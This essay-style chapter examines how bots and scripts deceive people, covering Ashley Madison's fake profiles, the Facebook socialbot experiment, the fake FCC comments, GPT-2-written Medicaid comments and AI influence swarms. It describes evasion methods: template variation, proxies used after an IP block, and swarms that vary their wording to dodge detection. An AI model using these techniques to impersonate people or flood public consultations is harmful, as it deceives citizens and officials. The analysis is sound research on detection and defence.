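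The company, which had renamed itself ruby, neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It paid about $1.66 million in total. The FTC estimated that Ashley Madison earned $47.4 million in the United States in 2015, so the payment equaled roughly thirteen days of those earnings. It also covered the security failures, so only part of it was a penalty for the bots.

### Four months with Ivana

Robert Epstein corresponded with "Ivana", a program, for much longer than Ashley Madison's bots could have kept up an exchange. He was unusually well qualified to recognize a program, because in the early 1990s he had directed the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the Turing test.

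He tells the story in Scientific American's *From Russia, with Love*. Ivana's photograph showed an attractive brunette who supposedly lived near him in California. She answered his first email affectionately and admitted she lived in Russia. Her warm letters, written in broken English, described her feelings for him and what she had told her parents and friends.

After two months Epstein became uneasy. Ivana never telephoned and was vague about meeting. She wrote repeatedly about her mother and her friends, but never about films, music or politics, and she ignored a remark about Vladimir Putin that should have interested her. In January she described a walk in the park with a friend. Epstein checked the weather in her city, Nizhniy Novgorod, and found it had been 12 degrees Fahrenheit (minus 11 Celsius) and snowing heavily. He asked her about it and got no answer. Finally, after writing to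 her for nearly four months, he sent her a line of random letters, signed "With love", and she replied with another long letter about her mother.

Epstein partly blamed himself, because he had wanted to believe that a beautiful young woman cared about him, but he also credited the programmer. Ivana's poor English lowered his expectations, so when she missed his point he could blame her English, much as people could attribute PARRY's odd answers to paranoia. Email made the deception even easier, because a long letter that ignores most of the last one seems less strange than a wrong answer in live chat.

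Epstein's conclusion that Ivana was a program is plausible, but nobody identified the program or its author. A person who sent prepared letters to many men without reading their replies would have produced the same correspondence, and some romance scams run by people work much like that. This makes the case weaker evidence about chatbots, but it is still good evidence about scripts, because fixed text held an expert's interest for months. Epstein's account mentions no request for money, so it is unclear what the sender wanted.

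### The victims' hopes and the site's design

Epstein and Ashley Madison's customers were already hoping for exactly the messages they got. The chatbot developer Bruce Wilcox thinks that many people online want to talk about sex, and that chatbots don't have to do much to convince them. A man who has just joined a dating site also has an innocent explanation for a stranger's "hi", because the site is for meeting strangers.

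Hope cannot explain the change in Canada, however. Fewer men there paid while the company had its bots switched off, though they presumably wanted affairs just as much. The site's design led hopeful men to pay. It welcomed each new member with the claim that it had thousands of women in his city looking for a discreet affair. It then showed him engagers alongside real members in the search results, and the payment page appeared when he was most curious.

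The men on Ashley Madison also could not talk to one another, which is why Newitz called the site an "anti-community." Two men who received the same greeting from the same woman might quickly have become suspicious, but each saw only his own inbox. Customers who felt cheated also had a strong reason to keep quiet. Morris cites a CNN report that when people disputed charges, the company told them it would send records of their activity to their homes, where a wife might see them.

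Salon's *Ashley Madison’s fembot fantasy* (2015) retells Newitz's account of the customer who did most to expose the bots before the hack. The man, who was in Orange County, California, kept getting notes asking "Are you online?" from women who had never looked at his profile. No single note would have looked odd, but he noticed the pattern, experimented a little, and then complained to the state's attorney general. More varied greetings might have delayed his discovery, as might a simple rule that a bot must view a man's profile before writing to him.

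### Did the customers know?

The company may not have deceived many people. Kushner raises the possibility that most customers suspected the women were fake and paid anyway because they enjoyed the flirtation, comparing the bots to Tokyo's hostess bars, where men pay for conversation. Users regularly complained about bots, so suspicion was not rare. The company also pointed out that 70% of its revenue came from repeat purchases, which it took as proof of "happy customers".

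The company had disclosed the profiles in its terms of service, but Light found that these ran to about 10,340 words and never used the word "bot". The terms stated that the company might create profiles to interact with non-paying users, that a computer generated the messages, that these were for the user's entertainment, and that the profiles were not conspicuously labelled. New members agreed to the terms by clicking a large button near a small, pale link to the text.

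The way the site worked makes it unlikely that customers were knowingly buying entertainment. The bots did not reply to ordinary paying members, so a man who bought credits to flirt with a program would have received no reply. He might have enjoyed the anticipation, but the free messages already gave him that. Customers' repeat purchases are weak evidence that they were knowingly buying entertainment, because by Deng's figures about two-thirds of the women whom paying men contacted were not bots. Men may have come back because real women had answered them, or because they still hoped that one would.

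Several customers also behaved like people who had been fooled. One man told CNN that he had demanded a refund because he discovered that the women were bots. Russell, who joined a class action to recover his $100, said he had relied on the women's messages and suspected bots only in retrospect, according to Top Class Actions. These men are not a representative sample, since customers who knew and didn't mind had no reason to sue.

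The company's conduct suggests it believed that customers didn't know about the bots and that it would lose money if they found out. *How Ashley Madison conned users into paying to flirt with fembots* (Reed, 2015) recounts that when California's attorney general asked about the fake profiles, the company blamed "criminal elements" and offered refunds to affected users. Its chief executive, Noel Biderman, discussed with lawyers how to disclose the bots without admitting wrongdoing. When someone added a section about the "angels" to Ashley Madison's Wikipedia page, Biderman emailed his staff that this was "really problematic", and a manager promised to change it back.

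Nobody seems to have surveyed the customers, and Light concludes that the available evidence cannot show how many understood that they were dealing with bots or how they felt about it. Customers were probably neither fully deceived nor fully aware. A man can know that a dating site has some fake profiles and still believe that the woman who has just written to him is real. A guess that one woman in three was fake would have been about right for the women whom paying members wrote to, but probably far too low for the women who had written to him before he paid.

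## Fake accounts on social networks and fake comments to government

Ashley Madison owned the site where its fake women appeared, so it could show them to any member it liked. Using fake accounts on somebody else's network is harder, because the accounts must survive the network's checks and real users must agree to connect with them. *The Socialbot Network*, by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, describes a 2011 test of how much software this takes, in which four computer scientists at the University of British Columbia ran 102 social bots on Facebook for eight weeks. A social bot is a program that runs a social media account and passes it off as a person's.

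### 102 bots on one machine

All the bots ran the same program on a single computer. They could read profiles, send and accept friend requests, and post status updates, which were random quotations and snippets from a website called iheartquotes. They could not hold a conversation. A central program selected which users to befriend.

The researchers set up the accounts by hand, 49 as men and 53 as women. Automatic registration would have meant paying a business to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, and they didn't want to support such businesses. Someone willing to pay could have had a thousand CAPTCHAs solved for about $1. Ready-made social bots sold on the black market for up to $29 each, so 102 of them would have cost at most about $3,000.

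The campaign went as follows:

1. The bots befriended one another, because a profile with a normal number of friends attracts more acceptances than an empty one.
2. They sent requests to 5,053 Facebook users picked at random, at a rate of 25 per bot per day to avoid triggering CAPTCHAs. Of these users, 976 accepted, or 19.3%. The female profiles did better (22.3%) than the male ones (15.9%).
3. The bots ended their friendships with each other, which removed a tell-tale cluster.
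4. For six weeks they read their new friends' lists of friends and sent requests to 3,517 of the people on them. This time 1,921 accepted, or 54.6%. The rate rose with the number of friends that the bot and the target had in common, reaching as much as 80%.

The bots sent 8,570 requests in all. The researchers report 3,055 acceptances, slightly more than the two rounds' combined total of 2,897.

By the second round, the program had a better position in the network but no more capability. People who share a friend tend to become friends, a pattern sociologists call triadic closure, and on Facebook the shared friend also serves as a reference. A user who sees that a friend is connected to a bot's profile may suppose that the two have met, even though the friend accepted the bot's request with just as little thought. The bots even received 331 friend requests from friends of the people who had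 accepted them.

Some of the rise in the acceptance rate may have come from asking different people. The second round of requests went to friends of people who had just accepted a stranger, and those friends may have been unusually trusting. They may also have been more sociable, and users with many friends had accepted more often in the first round. The experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of having a mutual friend, because the researchers didn't assign mutual friends at random.

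Facebook's automatic defences blocked only 20 of the 102 accounts. All 20 were female, and Facebook blocked them only after users had reported them as spam. In a pilot with 15 accounts that had no borrowed quotations and no initial circle of friends, Facebook blocked 93%. The pilot was small, but it suggests that adding these two features, which took very little effort, made the bots look much more like people.

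The operation gained contact with users and access to their personal data. Before the campaign, the bots could see the email addresses of 2.4% of the people they later befriended, and afterwards 71.8%. For birth dates, the share rose from 3.5% to 72.4%, and the bots could also see the birth dates of more than half of roughly a million friends of friends. A fraudster could use such details to make an email more convincing. But the researchers never asked their new friends to believe or do anything else, so the 80% measures how often users accepted friend requests, not how easily they could be persuaded. It may even be a poor measure of how many believed the bots were real people, since some users probably accept anybody.

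### 22 million comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. US agencies have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider the relevant ones. The FCC received more than 22 million, a record. Nearly 18 million were fake, according to an investigation that the New York Attorney General published in 2021. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports where they came from:

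| Who filed them | Fake comments | Position | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms working for the broadband industry | over 8.5 million | for repeal | real people's, without their consent |
| A 19-year-old college student in California | over 7.7 million | against repeal | invented |
| Unknown | over 1.6 million | against repeal | unclear, many with foreign addresses |

The student used a disposable email service and a website that generates fake names, according to TidBITS's *Broadband Companies Faked 8.5 Million FCC Net Neutrality Comments* (2021). *Myth vs. Fact*, a 2017 statement from the FCC chairman's office, counts 7,568,949 copies of a single sentence supporting "strong net neutrality". Nearly all came from 45,001 supposed people with addresses at fakemailgenerator.com, or about 168 copies each. The statement doesn't name a culprit, but the number of comments and the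 method fit the student.

The industry's campaign had a more elaborate plan. Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on it. Most of the signatures were to come from people who gave their details in return for marketing offers, which would appear beside a request to join the campaign against net neutrality. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* quotes the investigators' examples of these offers, which ranged from discounted children's films to free trials of "male enhancement products".

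Most of the time, the contractors didn't ask people for permission to submit comments in their names. One contractor, Fluent, supplied about 4.8 million comments and "never asked a single person for their consent", according to investigators quoted in Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments*. Another firm said its advertisements had persuaded 1.5 million people to take part, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from stolen records posted online the year before, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. One comment urging repeal was submitted in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

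The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. If the companies didn't know, they were the fraud's first victims, because they had paid for the consent of millions of citizens through a chain of subcontractors and received records copied from a database instead.

Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* explains how some of the comments on the repeal side varied their wording. A person divides a sentence into parts and writes several interchangeable phrases for each, such as "I strongly", "I want to" and "I'd like to" for the opening. A program then picks one phrase for each part. A sentence with eight parts and three options for each has 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. Two such sentences in a row have about 43 million, almost twice the number of comments the FCC received.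 One campaign of this type produced 1.3 million comments. The technique is no more advanced than ELIZA's reassembly rules and needs no user input.

Analyzing the comments in bulk exposed the deception. Before the FCC voted to repeal its net neutrality rules, the data scientist Jeff Kao ran all 22 million public comments through text-analysis software and found that more than 17 million were duplicates or close variants. Many of those were legitimate, because campaign groups often give supporters a standard text to send. But over a million comments for repeal were probably fake, and more than 99% of the unique comments written by people opposed repeal, as Fortune (2017) reported.

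### A filed comment and a changed rule

The FCC voted three to two for repeal in December 2017. This was the result the industry wanted, but not the one the student wanted. Fake comments probably did not decide the matter, since the chairman, Ajit Pai, had proposed the repeal before any of them arrived. In a letter to a congressman, the FCC (2018) maintained that it does not count comments for and against, and that those filed under false names had no effect on its decision. In the repeal order, the commission said it had not relied on the "non-substantive comments", according to Gulf Times. Vice reviewed the final rule and found that it cited no consumer comments.

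An agency that expects to be sued has good reason to make such statements, but this agency's conduct is consistent with them. It disregarded more than nine million fake comments on one side and nearly all the authentic ones.

The industry had hoped to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover", in the words of its internal documents, rather than to change a vote. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wanted Pai to be able to talk about the large number of comments supporting him, but the discovery of the fakes spoiled that plan. The student's comments may have been more useful to Pai than the industry's. When supporters of net neutrality pointed out that the public overwhelmingly agreed with them, his office replied that a third of all the comments were one sentence from a fake email generator. The fakes on both sides made the consultation worthless as a measure of opinion, which helped the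 side that already had the votes.

The first penalties came only in 2021, when Fluent and two other firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. The New York Attorney General later obtained $615,000 from three more. The firms in the first settlement had worked on over 100 other campaigns, which produced more than a million comments to federal agencies and 3.5 million signatures on letters and petitions. Nobody knows how many of these comments and signatures were genuine. Most consultations attract less attention than net neutrality did, so fake comments in them are more likely to go unnoticed.

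### Comments written by a language model

Kao could expose the 2017 fakes because they resembled one another. Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, wanted to know what would happen if fake comments didn't. In October 2019 he used a language model to write comments on Idaho's proposed change to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state wanted to make some recipients work or report on their work as a condition of coverage.

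Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released that year and anyone could download. He trained it further on 18,896 comments people had submitted on similar proposals in 17 other states, after replacing the names of states, cities and governors with Idaho's. The model then produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant. Some discussed the cost to the state or the burden of paperwork. Others included made-up personal histories, such as a social worker's 35 years of helping families.

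A short program on an old laptop pasted the comments into the government's web form, waiting for a random interval after each. After 897 comments the site stopped accepting connections from Weiss's address, so the program continued through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt. Within just over four days all 1,001 comments were on the public record, where they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments in the consultation. He put the cost at under $100.

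He then tested whether people could tell the difference, using 108 participants who had shown on obvious examples that they understood the task. Each judged 20 comments, drawn from 50 by the model and 50 by the public, and they were right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. They recognised only 31% of the machine's comments and 67% of the public's, so they answered "human" about two times in three whichever kind they were reading. Several of the real comments were often mistaken for the machine's because they contained typing errors or because the sender had left in the words "Insert Comment Here".

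The survey is weaker evidence for the model's skill than it looks. Weiss had discarded about half of the model output he read, so the participants were judging his editing as well as the model's writing. He also didn't show them any comments like those from 2017, which were made from search-and-replace templates. A person writes the phrases in such a template, so a single comment made from one might well have passed too. GPT-2's output was clearly more varied. Readers see one comment at a time, but an analyst can use software to compare thousands and detect that they came from a template.

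Weiss deliberately went no further than getting the comments filed. He told the government about them on the first working day after the consultation closed and withdrew them all. No official had to weigh them, so the test doesn't show whether they would have changed the decision.

The model's comments might have had more influence there than at the FCC. Courts had already blocked work requirements in three states because officials had not properly considered comments about people losing their coverage, and some of the model's comments made that argument. An agency must respond to every significant point, regardless of how many people raise it, so one good argument in a fake letter could matter more than a million copies of a slogan. If the argument is sound, it is hard to say what harm the false signature has done. The harm is clearer when a comment gives false evidence, such as the experience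 of a social worker who doesn't exist.

Opinions differ on how much language models change. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, argue that investigators caught the net neutrality fakes because they were crude, and that AI can now drown out real voices with comments that seem genuine. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center (2023) thought ChatGPT was unlikely to introduce new problems, given the safeguards agencies already had. The centre has a point about decisions, since an agency that weighs arguments is hard to sway with numbers. But one of the easiest safeguards, grouping identical letters and reading each text once, saves no work when the comments are varied. Greater capability does add to the danger here, mostly by using up officials' time. Confirming each commenter's email address or telephone number would slow down a language model as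 much as a student with a script, though it would end anonymous comments.

### The Russian accounts of 2016

The study of Russia's Internet Research Agency by Eady and colleagues measured people's opinions before and after, which was not done for the Facebook bots or the fake comments. Respondents placed themselves on 0-to-100 scales for eight issues, such as the border wall with Mexico, in April 2016 and again just before the November election. The researchers compared each person's later answers with their earlier ones, which cancels out lasting differences between people, and checked whether those with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their answers more. They did the same for the choice between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

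People who had seen more of the posts had not changed their views or votes more than people who had seen fewer. The best estimate was that the posts reduced Trump's vote share among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each, so an effect at the top of that range could matter in a close election. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, which would make the effect on the whole electorate much smaller. On 17 of 18 measures of issue positions and polarisation, the data ruled out anything beyond a small effect (0.2 standard deviations).

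One possible explanation is the quantity of other political material. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news organisations. The typical respondent's feed contained none from the Russian accounts.

The null result has limits. About 15 people received most of the exposure, so the estimates depend heavily on a few users, who mostly supported Trump already. The same posts might have affected undecided voters differently. The study did not assign the posts at random, so it cannot firmly establish whether they had an effect. It also covers only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content. An earlier study, published by Christopher Bail and colleagues in 2020, also found no substantial effect on Twitter users'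 attitudes, but its data came from late 2017, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts.

People largely ran the Russian accounts, so this was not a failure of simple software. They could follow the news, make jokes and answer back, which the Facebook bots could not, and they were good enough that ordinary Americans shared their posts. If writers with human abilities and an audience of millions had no detectable effect on opinion, a lack of capability probably wasn't what held the operation back. The Facebook bots succeeded with far less capability because they only needed people to click "accept".

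### Can anyone count the bots?

In these cases, unlike in much research on social bots, we know which accounts or comments were fake. Boshmaf and Weiss made their own, the New York investigators obtained company records, and Twitter identified the Russian accounts. Most claims about the number of bots on a network rest on software that guesses from an account's behaviour whether it is a bot. The most widely used tool, Indiana University's Botometer, scored Twitter accounts on how much they resembled known bots. Its developers estimated in 2017 that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots.

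Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested the bot-detection tool Botometer in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020). Over three months, they collected its scores for 4,134 English- and German-language accounts that they already knew to be bots or people. Botometer misclassified many people as bots and many bots as people, and it was less accurate in German. The scores also changed over time, so the same account could be classified as human one week and as a bot later.

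Even a fairly accurate detector will overestimate the number of bots when bots are rare. If 100 of 10,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people will flag 90 bots and 990 people. A researcher who trusts it will report that nearly 11% of the accounts are bots when the true figure is 1%, and more than nine in ten of the flagged accounts will belong to people.

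Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil think this is roughly what happened. For *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies* (2022), they inspected hundreds of accounts that published research had counted as social bots, and did not find a single bot among them. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to ordinary people using Twitter in unremarkable ways, and Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the studies had been investigating Botometer's errors.

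Botometer's developers have warned users against treating a score above a cut-off as proof. Gallwitz and Kreil's method has a weakness too, because they judged accounts by looking at them, and Weiss's participants couldn't recognise a machine's comments that way. An inspection years later will also miss accounts that the platform has since deleted. But Gallwitz and Kreil's criticism of the large counts is convincing. It shows that we have no reliable figure, though not that social bots are rare everywhere. Any argument that assumes millions of bots swayed an election needs better evidence than a detector's total.

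### From botnets to swarms

The newest worry is about fake accounts that language models run with little human help. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case and defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt as people respond, need minimal supervision and work across several platforms. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, wrote the paper with 21 co-authors, including Filippo Menczer, who leads the Botometer work.

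They use the Russian operation to show the limits of human staff, who are expensive, work in shifts and can try only so many messages. A swarm could stay active around the clock, run millions of small experiments and spread whichever wording worked best. It could find receptive communities and address each in its own slang. Because its members would not repeat each other, it could also escape the kind of text comparison that exposed the net neutrality comments. Readers would then see what looked like many independent citizens with the same view.

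The argument is strongest on detection, where Weiss's experiment supports it with a model that is now very old. The advance in targeting is smaller than it sounds, because the Facebook bots of 2011 already mapped people's friendships and used them to get friend requests accepted. The argument is weakest on changing opinions. Schroeder and colleagues note that language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory conversations, but participants in such experiments have agreed to pay attention. A swarm would have to win that attention from people with 141 other political posts in their feeds. Better targeting might achieve this, and there is much room to improve on the Russian accounts, which mostly reached people who agreed with them, but nobody has yet shown it in the field.

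The evidence since then is mixed. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear sign by October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They cite tests in which small models on ordinary computers cut the time and cost of writing political posts in the voice of an invented person, but add that nobody has tested such models in a coordinated real campaign. One state-backed operation published more articles after it switched to AI, and readers in a survey experiment found them no less credible. These results don't show whether the articles changed readers' minds.

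A good swarm would be hard to detect, so a lack of evidence counts for less than it would with older botnets. But that reasoning could excuse a lack of evidence forever, so it is weak on its own. The operations investigators have found are often still crude. The pro-Russian "Pravda" network, which the 2025 paper offers as a sign of things to come, copies the same articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Its apparent purpose is to get the articles into the training data of language models, and repetition may be enough for that.

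Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying the strategy, local knowledge and trusted accounts, and models producing translations and many variations of the text. Accounts are likely to remain a bottleneck no matter what models can write. Several of the remedies in the 2025 paper address the supply of accounts, including stronger proof that an account belongs to a person and action against companies that sell fake engagement.

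The size of the online audience is another limit. In the African countries that the 2026 paper examines, radio is still the most widely used source of news, and in 2025 only 36% of people in the region used the internet, against 74% worldwide. A swarm could not reach most people there directly, but it could reach the journalists, officials and politicians who are online. Some of them might mistake the views of a few thousand invented citizens for public opinion and repeat on the air what they had read.

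## Scam scripts and the economics of the unconvincing email

Sending money to a stranger is a much bigger step than accepting a friend request, yet one of the oldest scripts for getting people to do it is also one of the least believable. In advance-fee fraud, a stranger promises the victim a large sum and asks for a smaller payment to release it, as in the familiar emails about a fortune stuck in Nigeria. Nigerian fraudsters sent similar offers by post and fax in the 1980s, and the New York Times had already called such a letter "An Old Swindle Revived" in 1898, according to Priceonomics.

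### The Spanish prisoner

Early scam letters usually came from a man supposedly in a Spanish jail. The Appendix's *Proto-Spam* (2013) describes a series of them from British police files. In 1905 "Luis Ramos" told Paul Webb, a London shopkeeper, that he was dying in a military prison and had £37,000 in an English bank, with the receipt in a secret drawer in his confiscated luggage. He begged Webb to rescue the luggage and his 14-year-old daughter. A supposed prison chaplain later reported Ramos's death and enclosed a will, a death certificate and a newspaper notice. The swindlers named their price, £59, only at that stage.

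Webb went to the police. The fraudster had already sent him a letter addressed to a Mr McGill, and other families reported letters to relatives who had died years before. Despite these mistakes, Margaret McAllister in Scotland sent the chaplain £60. In the 1930s and 1940s, "Vincente Olivier" of Mexico City used a typewriter and took his targets from the directory *Who's Who*. He could send more letters than Ramos but rarely included supporting documents. Email later made the first message almost free to send, though dealing with the people who wrote back still took work.

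### Herley's model

Cormac Herley based a model he developed at Microsoft Research on that remaining work. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), he noted that 51% of the scam emails in an online collection named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries. By 2011 Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". The scammers were already inventing the dead millionaire in their story, so they could easily have named a different country.

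Herley argues that a fraudster mainly wants replies from people who are likely to pay. Each reply starts a long correspondence, sometimes with telephone calls, and the fraudster wastes that effort if the person backs out before paying. An absurd email puts off most of the people who would eventually have backed out.

The model has these parts:

- **N** is the number of people who get the email. Some of them are "viable", meaning that they would pay in the end if the fraudster pursued them.
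- **d** is the victim density, the share of the N people who are viable.
- **G** is the net gain from pursuing a viable person.
- **C** is the cost of pursuing someone who never pays.
- **tp**, the true positive rate, is the share of viable people whom the fraudster pursues.
- **fp**, the false positive rate, is the share of everyone else whom he pursues.

His expected profit is then

N × (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C)

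If the scammer pursues everyone, tp and fp both equal 1, and he makes money only if d is greater than C / (G + C). When C is zero, even one victim makes the scheme profitable. This is roughly the position of an ordinary spammer whose sales page completes each sale without his involvement.

Suppose a fraudster emails a million people, of whom 100 are viable. Each victim brings in $2,000, and each person who drops out wastes $20 of labour. Pursuing everyone would be profitable only if more than about 1% of them (20 / 2,020) were viable, and here only 0.01% are. The table compares the results of pursuing everyone with those of sending each of two emails and pursuing only the people who answer.

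| Approach | Viable people pursued | Others pursued | Gain | Wasted labour | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue all recipients | 100 | 999,900 | $200,000 | $19,998,000 | −$19,798,000 |
| Plausible email (90% of the viable answer, and 1 in 100 of the rest) | 90 | 9,999 | $180,000 | $199,980 | −$19,980 |
| Implausible email (50% of the viable answer, and 1 in 10,000 of the rest) | 50 | about 100 | $100,000 | about $2,000 | about $98,000 |

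The plausible email attracts 40 more victims but still loses money because nearly 10,000 other people also answer it. A better writer or a more capable program that improved only the first message would therefore make this fraudster poorer.

These numbers are invented, and they assume that the implausible email sorts people extremely well. Herley also considers a fraudster with a more modest ability. Given one viable person and one who is not, this fraudster can tell which is which 90% of the time. He ranks all the recipients from most to least promising and works down the list until the next group would cost as much as it brought in. That point comes when

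(increase in tp) / (increase in fp) = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

In the example, the right-hand side is about 100, so the fraudster should stop once the share of viable people he reaches is no longer growing 100 times as fast as the share of the others. On Herley's curve for this fraudster, he pursues only about 5 of the 100 viable people, along with some 290 others, and makes a profit of roughly $4,600. He leaves the other 95 alone, although they would have paid.

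### When victims become rarer

Herley found that when viable victims become rarer, the number of people defrauded falls more than proportionally. In his example, a victim is worth nine times the cost of a wasted pursuit, and the fraudster has the 90% ability described above. When the density of viable victims drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the fraudster has to be choosier, and the share of them he pursues falls from 82% to 34%. Because there are also a tenth as many of them, the number of people defrauded falls about 24-fold.

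The effect is far stronger when viable victims are rare. If a victim is worth 100 times the cost of a wasted pursuit, a drop in the density of viable victims from 1 in 100,000 people to 1 in a million cuts the number the fraudster can profitably find about 1,000-fold. Even before that drop, the fraudster could profitably find only a handful in a population of 200 million.

The fraudster could do better by learning to recognise the people he can defraud more accurately, but he needs many examples to learn from, and such people are rare. He may also run out of money first. If each pursuit costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a fraudster with $10,000 has a 60% chance of going broke before he finds his first victim, even if a single success would bring in $20,000. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) extends this reasoning to financially motivated cybercrime in general, where attackers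 need either costs that stay low as they reach more people or an efficient way to find the right targets.

An implausible email efficiently finds the people most likely to fall for a scam because skeptical recipients ignore it. This argument depends on the effort needed to pursue each reply, so a program that could carry on the correspondence with little human effort would weaken the reason for putting skeptical people off.

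### Cunning or lack of skill

Herley's arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't establish that Nigerian emails are implausible for this reason. The most damaging objection, from Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, is that he knew which countries the emails mentioned but not which emails made money. The crude email might be "the weapon of the weak scammer", sent mostly by beginners who earn almost nothing, while a few fraudsters with better stories make most of the profit.

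The same essay offers simpler reasons for the format. Fraudsters may have copied it from successful relatives and friends. Some victims travel to check the story, and a fraudster in Nigeria can show them an office and an accomplice who poses as a minister, which would be hard to arrange in Romania. Nigeria's oil wealth and reputation for corruption also suit a story about hidden millions.

Many of the senders do seem to be in Nigeria. In 2013 a hacker obtained the customer list of a service that sold software for secretly recording what people type. Krebs on Security (2013) found more than 3,000 paying customers on it, many of them apparently advance-fee and romance scammers with internet addresses in Nigeria. They paid $25 to $33 a month for an amateurish product that let anyone with a web browser read the stolen data. This is consistent with the senders being imitators with little technical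 skill.

Imitators could use a good method without understanding it. If fraudsters who write plausible emails spend their time on people who never pay, some will give up, and newcomers will copy those who remain. Herley's model could then explain why the format survived even if nobody chose it for its absurdity.

flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* dismisses the argument as a tautology, like observing that some fish bite worms. That is unfair, because the argument makes a prediction that could be false. An implausible email should get fewer replies, but a larger share of the people who reply should lose money.

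Modic and Anderson's *It's All Over but the Crying* (2015) provides a rough test of Herley's argument. Of the 6,609 people surveyed, 146 had responded to advance-fee emails and 57 had lost something. For phishing emails, which pretend to come from a bank or a system administrator, 917 had responded and 202 had lost something. That is about four losses for every ten responses to advance-fee emails and about two for every ten to phishing, as Herley would expect. However, the participants had volunteered through a BBC website, and a "loss" could be of time or hope as well as money. Fake auctions had the highest ratio, with 325 losses for 407 responses, although more people found them plausible. An auction needs no long correspondence, so it falls outside the situation Herley describes, but the result shows that a believable offer can also lead to losses for a large share of the people who respond.

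In *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?* (2015), Jakobsson and Yen argue that fraudsters are replacing crude emails with credible ones. They asked 107 people to identify the main risk in each of eight messages. People did best on the two traditional Nigerian emails. On messages aimed at particular groups, such as people who had advertised on Craigslist, between 42% and 63% of participants gave answers showing no awareness of the real danger. Both researchers worked for anti-fraud companies, which had an interest in the threat. Their results don't contradict Herley, because he assumes that nearly everyone recognises a Nigerian email. His argument depends on how much labour each message requires of the fraudster per dollar earned, which they didn't measure.

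Herley's calculation leaves out spam filters. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Far-Fetched Scams Separate the Gullible from Everyone Else* (2012), a contributor to the filter SpamAssassin remarked that software can easily detect comical nonsense. Jakobsson and Yen found a related problem by accident when they sent old scam messages to three Gmail accounts set up to reply "Thanks!" automatically. The replies worked on only one account, which received 90% of the messages in its inbox, while the other two received about 2%. Gmail was apparently more likely to deliver a sender's messages to the inbox once somebody had replied, which favours emails that many people answer.

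The evidence supports Herley's general point that persuading more people to reply can reduce profit. We don't know whether this explains the Nigerian emails, because nobody outside the business has the fraudsters' records of replies and payments.

### Manuals in the scam compounds

Organised investment fraud starts with a believable message, often a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. The sender builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months, then introduces the victim to a fake cryptocurrency platform. The scam is commonly called pig butchering, and *Victim as a Service* (2025) gives one estimate of $75 billion in direct losses between 2020 and 2024. Traffickers have forced many of the senders to work in guarded compounds.

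For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the rest included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. They worked out the structure of a division of about 300 people in Myanmar from insiders' accounts, floor plans survivors drew, and staffing data that personnel staff confirmed.

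The researchers divide the work into three stages:

1. **Hook.** Workers contact large numbers of strangers and find out who is receptive and has money.
2. **Line.** They build trust through frequent personal messages, gradually mentioning their own success as investors.
3. **Sinker.** Senior staff take over and get the victim to invest.

In the Myanmar division, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. Managers gave them detailed manuals on how to guide a conversation, answer objections and keep an invented character consistent. A Malaysian survivor said that workers "just had to copy and paste" dialogue, though they also had extensive training in manipulation. The manuals let the compound put people to work quickly even if they had no experience of fraud and little talent for charming strangers.

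The invented characters also reduced how much the people playing them needed to know. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Her managers had picked that industry because it made her seem too well off to want men's money, and because most men wouldn't ask much about it. Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist for a similar reason, to keep the conversation away from topics that would require stored knowledge.

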